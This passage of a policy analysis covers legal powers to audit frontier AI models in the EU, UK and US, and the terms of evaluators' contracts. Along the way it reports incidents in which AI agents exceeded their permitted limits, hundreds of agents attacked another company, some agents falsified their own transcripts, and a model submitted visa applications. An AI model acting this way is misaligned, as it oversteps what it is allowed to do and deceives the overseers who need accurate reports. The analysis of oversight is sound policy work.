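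The Commission sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, independent outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission did not name any recipients.

The letters are titled "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether companies had to answer. According to Mondaq, a simple request creates no duty to reply for some AI systems that the AI Office also supervises, and the Commission can fine only those who answer falsely. The rules for models are stricter. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lists failure to comply as a ground for a fine, so a model developer that ignored one of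 these letters would risk a fine.

The Commission took a harder tone in September. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the requests followed incidents in which AI agents had exceeded their permitted limits. It also reports that a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. These environments would partly answer the question Regnier left open in May and make an Article 92 evaluation far more practical.

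By 11 October, according to Arab48, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The requests did not mean that it had found a breach. Mätzler, writing on 2 December, saw them as a clear break with the "very cooperative" supervision of the previous year. So far, the published accounts describe the Commission requesting and reviewing information, but they do not describe an order to open a model, which will be the main test of Article 92.

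### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't require developers to hire independent evaluators. The closest thing to such a requirement is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission, and it came out in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed, while Meta announced in 2025 that it would not.

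Signatories to the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company started looking early and still couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

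The first exception is sensible for small updates, though it relies on the company's own comparison of the two models. The second could become a large loophole because few organisations can do this work. A company that makes unattractive offers, or interprets "qualified" very strictly, might truthfully report that nobody suitable was available.

The Code gives outside evaluators no rights they can enforce. If a signatory shuts them out, only the Commission can act, and a company that never signed can try to show compliance in some other way. The Commission seems to be checking, since its August requests covered outside evaluation among other subjects. Under Article 101, it must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

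Seth and Sankarapu compared the evidence that AI laws around the world accept with what outside checkers can verify, and rated the EU's systemic-risk rules as only partly checkable. Companies can largely satisfy Article 55 with documents and tests of a model's answers, and any deeper access they give outside evaluators is voluntary. The Commission's July regulation improves on this only for experts the Commission appoints. Evaluators hired by companies under the Code still depend on what the company will agree to.

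### Britain tests by agreement

AISI has had some of the best access of any outside body. In May 2026, while the Commission was still talking to Anthropic about Mythos, The Decoder described AISI as the only authority of its kind to have tested the model directly. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. It ran these tests under what its director, Henry de Zoete, called "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers" in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who heads the Commons committee on business and trade.

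Two incidents in September 2026 showed how little such arrangements guarantee. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without giving it to AISI for testing first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, although American bodies did get access. De Zoete's letter cites Anthropic as saying that no organisation outside the US had the model. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

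On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro by the time of its report.

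If Politico is right, Washington asked for AISI's testing to be delayed, which is milder than a ban. But a test that can start only after the launch is too late to influence it. The request would put a company in a much more awkward position if the Commission had ordered access under Article 92, because complying with Washington would then risk a European fine. AISI cannot impose a comparable penalty.

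Other British bodies can compel companies to provide information. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, can do so when it investigates the use of personal data, but this power doesn't cover testing a model for dangerous capabilities. In 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but by September 2026 it had not published a bill that would give AISI a right to test those models.

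## What can American authorities and legally required auditors demand?

As of early December 2026, no American official has a legal power like the European Commission's to open up an AI model and test it. Officials can demand documents and sworn testimony, mostly under laws older than the AI industry. California and New York have passed laws that make developers publish and report certain information, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. A bill in Congress would give auditors a right of access backed by fines and court orders.

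### Investigations that need no AI law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers or treat them unfairly. When it investigates, it can send a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that covers documents, written answers and testimony under oath. The recipient can ask the agency to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal judge to enforce it, and judges usually do if the request is reasonably specific and relevant to a lawful inquiry. The company risks punishment for contempt of court only if it defies the judge's order. This process can take months, but a company can't end it by paying one capped fine, as it might in Europe.

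On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, in a probe it had opened that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the probe extended to METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Two weeks later the agency sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an Axios source, reports that the FTC wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and plans to question top executives.

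The request for marketing material shows how a consumer law can reach safety records. If a company has advertised its safeguards, the FTC can ask for internal records that would show whether the advertising is true. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* describes a similar approach in an earlier investigation, in which the FTC demanded all of OpenAI's public statements about its products' capabilities and risks. This approach is weaker against a developer that promises its customers very little about safety, because the FTC has less to check.

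METR's place in the probe matters because the FTC can send a demand to anyone who holds relevant documents, including an organisation that has done nothing wrong. A promise of confidentiality to a developer generally doesn't excuse the recipient from answering. Officials could therefore get evidence from an evaluator's files that the developer would prefer to withhold. Developers may respond by letting evaluators take away less material.

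The FTC can also study an industry without accusing anyone, by ordering companies to file reports under section 6(b) of its founding statute. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, asking among other things how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). It had earlier sent compulsory orders to OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers.

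None of these powers is well suited to testing a model. A file of weights is arguably an electronic record, but a judge would want to know why a consumer-protection inquiry needed it. The public also gains little directly, because the FTC must generally keep what it collects confidential unless it uses the material in a case or publishes a report. Politics also affects how hard the agency presses. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's new AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation.

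State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws, enforce their demands in state courts and don't need to wait for the federal government to act. They also supervise charities, which gives California and Delaware separate authority over OpenAI. In mid-October 2026, Engadget reports, eight of them sued OpenAI for allegedly breaking consumer-protection laws, and California's attorney general filed his own suit the following month. The November 2026 midterm elections may lead to more such cases. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count five states where Democrats won the attorney general's office from Republicans, including Texas and Ohio.

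Congressional committees often begin an inquiry with a letter, which nobody is legally bound to answer. A response becomes compulsory only when the committee issues a subpoena. Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His party will lose control of the Senate in January, so Democratic chairs will decide whether to follow up with subpoenas. Many of them sound willing, and after the election Senator Ed Markey joked about how much paper his colleagues would need.

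A committee can also publish what it obtains, including trade secrets, which makes a congressional subpoena more threatening to a secretive company than an FTC demand. Enforcement is less certain, though. Either chamber can vote to hold a witness in criminal contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and in 2027 it will still answer to President Trump. A statute also lets the Senate sue a private company to enforce its subpoena. The House can sue too, but it has no comparable statute, and a long case may outlast the two-year Congress that issued the subpoena.

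### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the omission and keep the original for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

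SB 53 doesn't require an audit or give any outsider access to a model. The company sends the state its own summary of a risk assessment. But a company that breaks its published framework violates the law, so the attorney general has a legal reason to use his general powers to ask for the records behind the framework.

The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and the Hugging Face attack shows how narrow that duty is. An incident counts if it falls into one of four categories:

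- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

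About 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Most people would call this a loss of control, but it falls outside the first three categories because nobody reported an injury and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

The fourth category is less clear than Goyal and colleagues suggest. OpenAI had not designed the evaluation to make agents deceive it, yet some falsified their own transcripts. A regulator could have argued that this was deception outside a test "designed to elicit" it, but would still have had to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the company judges first.

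New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act does not require an audit.

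Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to obtain annual independent audits from 2028. An audit law of this type doesn't give the public a right to look inside the company, but it prohibits a developer from turning every auditor away.

Two other California bills concern auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would have a better defence if sued over an injury. A certifier could refuse to certify a company that did not cooperate, but could not compel it to cooperate. AB 1405, which the state Assembly passed in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and a way to report misconduct. It would not require anyone to hire an auditor.

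### Voluntary review in Washington

The federal government relies on agreements with developers to test AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models mostly for national-security risks such as cyberattacks. Hatheway notes that CAISI announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She objects that CAISI calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is an odd role for an independent examiner.

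An executive order followed in June, and the administration drew up a framework under which companies could submit their advanced models for government review. Participation is voluntary, and the law gives the president little choice about that. An executive order directs federal agencies, and it can't impose a new duty on a private company unless an existing statute allows it. (The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, is the usual candidate.)

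The framework is also secret. Semafor reports that officials briefed a handful of companies on it and told them the administration would not publish it. Companies that weren't briefed worried that they couldn't sensibly volunteer for a process they knew little about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Thierer's fear is plausible. Politico's report that the White House asked developers to delay Britain's access to new models suggests that officials can get a lot by asking. But an outsider can't tell from an unpublished document what the government tests, what it does with the results, or whether any company has refused. The government may well have excellent access, but that access depends on the companies' goodwill and their fear of displeasing the White House.

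Officials have been just as vague about incident reports. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted visa applications through the State Department's website. The White House's "Super Intelligence Force" responded by declaring that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national-security obligation for all AI companies (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, and it remains a firm request until a statute or regulation backs it up. A week later the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days from 4 October, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations.

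### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill that would create access rights is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department and require two kinds of audit for companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

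| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the safeguards good enough? |
| Who does it | A competent third party | An organisation licensed by the Under Secretary |
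| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, from those with a licence |
| How often | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which then publishes a redacted copy | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |

Compliance auditors can access all "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information that they reasonably need. The developer may pay them, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises or forbid them to take notes, which could slow their work. The bill requires security rules for the licensed verifiers to be "narrowly tailored", and verifiers must describe any important limit on their access in their reports.

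If this law had existed in July 2026, and OpenAI had already hired a licensed verifier, the Under Secretary could have ordered a special assessment after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could not have ruled out questions about its safeguards, because a verifier must assess them. The investigators could have demanded the wider data that they instead proposed as an option, and the government would have received their findings at the same time as OpenAI.

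Refusing access would cost a developer up to $1 million a day per violation. One continuous violation would cost at most $365 million a year, less than the European Union's maximum fine for any company with a worldwide turnover above about $12 billion. The more important threat is that the Justice Department could ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to comply. A company that ignored it would be in contempt, and judges can keep increasing the penalties until the company complies.

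Under the bill, verifiers could not go to court themselves, but if denied access they could refer the matter to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had opted in to the scheme. The state officials could sue if the federal government did not act, although a later federal suit over the same violations would put theirs on hold. The public would get a summary and a redacted report. Officials could challenge an excessive redaction before the Under Secretary, but members of the public could not, and the verifiers' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

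The drafting is unclear about how much of a compliance audit the government would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general a redacted version on request, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full text. The verification rules are clearer, because the developer and verifier must give both officials the unredacted report and its supporting material on request.

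The bill would also widen the duty to report incidents to include loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. It doesn't define "loss of control", but an attack by hundreds of agents on an outside company would probably qualify if the model had used enough computing power to fall under the act. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident from when it knew enough for a "reasonable belief" that one had happened. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation by 27 June, so lawyers could have argued over when the 72 hours began.

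The European rules leave doubt about whether they cover models that a company never places on the market. The American bill largely avoids this doubt because its duties extend to developers' internal use of their models, and a company counts as a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a large enough one.

If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a fresh finding (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Defying an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. No federal body could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, so the provision would also limit informal pressure. The Secretary could not use this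 power to make a company share a model.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records only the bill's introduction on 23 July and its referral to two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on the most advanced models. But it warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

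An older Senate bill, which has not become law, would give the government itself more power. In September 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and provide code, training data and weights on request. They could not release a model without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. This is closer to a licence than an audit. It would also let the government obtain copies of the industry's most valuable and dangerous files, which is a serious security objection.

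### Federal law against state law

The federal government has tried several times to block state AI rules without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a bill. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argued in response that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state statute.

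The civil-liberties group has the stronger legal argument, because overriding state law normally takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. But a state can back down before a court rules. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

Congress could settle the matter, and the first drafts would have done so in the developers' favour. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a June draft of the wider package from which the FRONTIER Act came could override three state laws on developers of the most advanced models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the laws of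 California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The bill might have ended the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let a state keep any law more protective than the federal one. The full text of that version isn't public yet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change helps access, because states could add to the federal rules. But somebody would have to decide which law was "more protective" if, for example, Illinois required a broader audit than the federal law but set a smaller fine.

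The industry would prefer a single set of rules. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that conflicting state rules burden small companies most. That is a fair concern about AI law in general but a weak one about these laws, because their main duties fall on companies with very large revenues or budgets. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a federal proposal to override state law for three years, telling the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

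### The argument over compulsory audits

The best argument for compulsory audits is that, when audits are voluntary, a company that opens itself to harsh criticism gains little over a rival that lets nobody in. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers now grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can influence what an evaluator examines, when, and what it publishes. Evaluators who depend on invitations also feel pressure, as METR admitted after the Hugging Face inquiry. That pressure would ease if every large developer had to have an auditor.

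Cost is the weakest objection to the audits. Industry critics have attacked the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. But the FRONTIER Act's audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so an audit would cost little compared with computing. The main burden is the time senior engineers must spend answering auditors' questions, which could matter for a new company with few such engineers.

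The worry about box-ticking is more serious. A compliance audit checks whether a company keeps its own promises, and a vague framework is easy to keep. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would help if the requirements are demanding. Verification under the bill would address a better question, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. But security specialists, who can judge how easily someone could misuse a model, have no special skill in estimating its benefits to medicine or the economy, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite answers about the same model.

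A developer that picks its own auditor may also look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want rules against this, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the board that inspects the accountants of American public companies. The FRONTIER Act's licensing system would provide part of that oversight. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

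But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organisations would take the work without some protection, since one missed danger could bankrupt them, but this much would leave a careless verifier with little to lose except its licence. It would be safer for the Under Secretary to assign verifiers and collect their fees from developers. The bill already makes large developers pay the department for registration, so the department would have a way to collect the fees.

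The hardest problem is finding enough auditors. Hatheway writes that most of the researchers able to evaluate the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Outside evaluators often depend on those companies as well. METR, for example, receives free computing credits from developers whose models it tests. The bill requires a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry, and a strict reading might exclude some of the few groups with experience.

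The bill deals sensibly with a possible shortage of verifiers. Developers would have a year to comply, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier with room for a client. A shortage would therefore delay the duty for everyone, whereas the European code lets a single company excuse itself by reporting that it found nobody qualified. The drawback is a long wait, since the Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules on top of that year.

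## Can independent evaluators and researchers insist on access?

An independent evaluator can insist only on what its contract with the developer promises, and the contracts announced since September 2026 leave most decisions about access to the developer. Researchers without a contract can use a public model like any other customer, but the company may close their accounts if they test it in ways its terms forbid. Researchers have an enforceable right to data under the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, but it applies to AI chatbots only in limited ways.

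### Control over publication

Evaluators have often given developers a say over their reports in return for access. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought and a version with the guardrails off, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Anthropic had even more control over a review that METR published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that under terms agreed earlier, Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but it doesn't show how often companies use such a veto, because a vetoed review isn't published.

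In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Reuters, they still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

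Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

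OpenAI's reply leaves a lot depending on what counts as "confidential". Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company that defines the term broadly enough could block publication almost as effectively as it could with a veto.

The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, since someone who has seen one developer's training methods could take them to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But an observer would make frank conversations with staff less likely, and the ban would restrict some of the few people who can do this work to one developer at a time. The ban also wouldn't solve the harder problem that a secret can itself be evidence of danger. A new training method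 might be commercially valuable and also be the reason a model learned to deceive.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a more generous arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic now sorts evaluators into three levels, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact their work and they can dispute the redactions in public. Only METR has the top level, which adds access close to an employee's.

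Anthropic's staff can talk to METR's six people as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the company compares this to banking supervision, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't remove them.

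### What the embedded evaluators agreed to

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The two had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. By mid-October, Anthropic described all its partnerships except the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic could probably approve or block Faculty's reports under its stated policy for new firms. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report", which is a good argument for giving Faculty broader access and publication rights soon.

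Two of the assignments OpenAI gave its four evaluators in November concern reinforcement learning and alignment. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores. Alignment is how far a model does what its developer intends.

| Developer | Evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Access agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
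| Anthropic | Faculty | Model tests, simulated attacks, whether models behave as intended | More limited than METR's |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training records |
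| OpenAI | Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| OpenAI | Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals | Training runs, to find and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models, with no public definition |

In October, METR had asked developers to let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, Mother Jones quotes METR as wanting access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

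METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes fairly close to this. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second METR project, on how well OpenAI monitors its models, still required METR and OpenAI to agree on its scope.

One run is a sensible place to start, since nobody can examine a whole company in a few weeks. But the scope determines which problems an evaluator can find. As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry left out much the same subject.

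Apollo's experience suggests that evaluators can accept a scope they consider too narrow. In EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer. The article doesn't make clear whether OpenAI tightened the terms after the pilot began or Apollo was complaining about terms it had signed. Apollo had already said the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Its decision to go ahead is understandable, because some evidence is better than none, but it shows OpenAI that an evaluator will accept such terms.

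#### Staff and conversations

OpenAI can screen the people Transluce sends for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, as any company would want. Its control over whom evaluators can talk to is more worrying. Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list, and if anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

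Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This stops Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, but not what the employee said. Employees may also say little to Apollo. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information during an outside collaboration on safety.

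#### Redactions and unreleased models

The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI will see the text first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms on redactions are a little better, since OpenAI can't request one simply because a finding is unfavourable.

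Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the contract forbids it to publish results about such models. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model, so a similar clause would have kept nearly all of the investigators' findings from the public. OpenAI's worry about revealing unreleased products is legitimate, but the contract could have protected them while still letting Transluce describe dangerous behaviour without technical detail. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which can at least act on them.

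Delaying publication can also weaken a report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems evaluators find before the evaluators publish. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but if the finding is that managers ignored a warning, it mostly gives the company time to prepare its response.

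#### Payment

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing power, equipment and office space. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some. This may well be useful safety work, but it resembles consulting more than an audit. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

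### Could anyone enforce these promises?

Suppose Transluce asked OpenAI for another set of transcripts and OpenAI refused. Transluce's terms allow it to request more access, but OpenAI decides, so a refusal wouldn't breach the contract. Transluce could complain to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go straight to the committee, but all of these people work for OpenAI or its parent. Transluce has also promised to report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Public reporting is its strongest sanction, but it works only if OpenAI cares about the embarrassment.

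A court could help if OpenAI broke a definite promise, for example by shutting Transluce out in the second week. But courts usually award money for a broken contract and seldom order two parties to keep working together. An evaluator that takes no fee would struggle to show much financial loss. Transluce's published terms don't cover what happens if OpenAI ends the pilot early. Evaluators would be in a stronger position if their contracts set a minimum period, limited the grounds for ending it and let them keep their notes afterwards.

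Publication rights are easier to defend than access rights, because evaluators can use them without the company's help. An evaluator with a clear right to publish can release a report over the company's objection, leaving the company to sue and convince a judge that the report broke the contract. Access always requires the company's cooperation, so a promise to allow publication may be more useful than an equally firm promise of access.

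Altman's pledge of employee-like access created no contract, but American courts sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on to their detriment. An evaluator that had hired staff because of the pledge could try that argument. It would probably fail because Altman specified no evaluator, start date or detailed terms. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why those conversations were happening, given what Altman had promised.

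The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed on 29 September, adds even less that anyone could enforce. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. Anthropic describes this commitment as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", while OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, describes it as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord does not specify how much evaluators should see, who should choose them or whether they can publish. A developer could therefore hire a firm it liked for a narrow review and plausibly claim to have complied. OpenAI presented its November pilots as supporting its commitments under the accord, which are easier to meet than Altman's pledge.

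Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it gives evaluators and the public no legal grounds to sue. The Federal Trade Commission might penalise a company for falsely advertising its audits as independent, but that would not necessarily give an evaluator access.

Evaluators could also set minimum terms themselves. In September they published an open letter listing conditions for their work, which more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The main conditions are independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. The letter has no legal force, but the companies need credible evaluators to keep their promises, and there are few of them. If those evaluators rejected bad terms together, the developers would have to improve them, but so far the evaluators haven't done this. Rumman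 Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### Researchers without a contract

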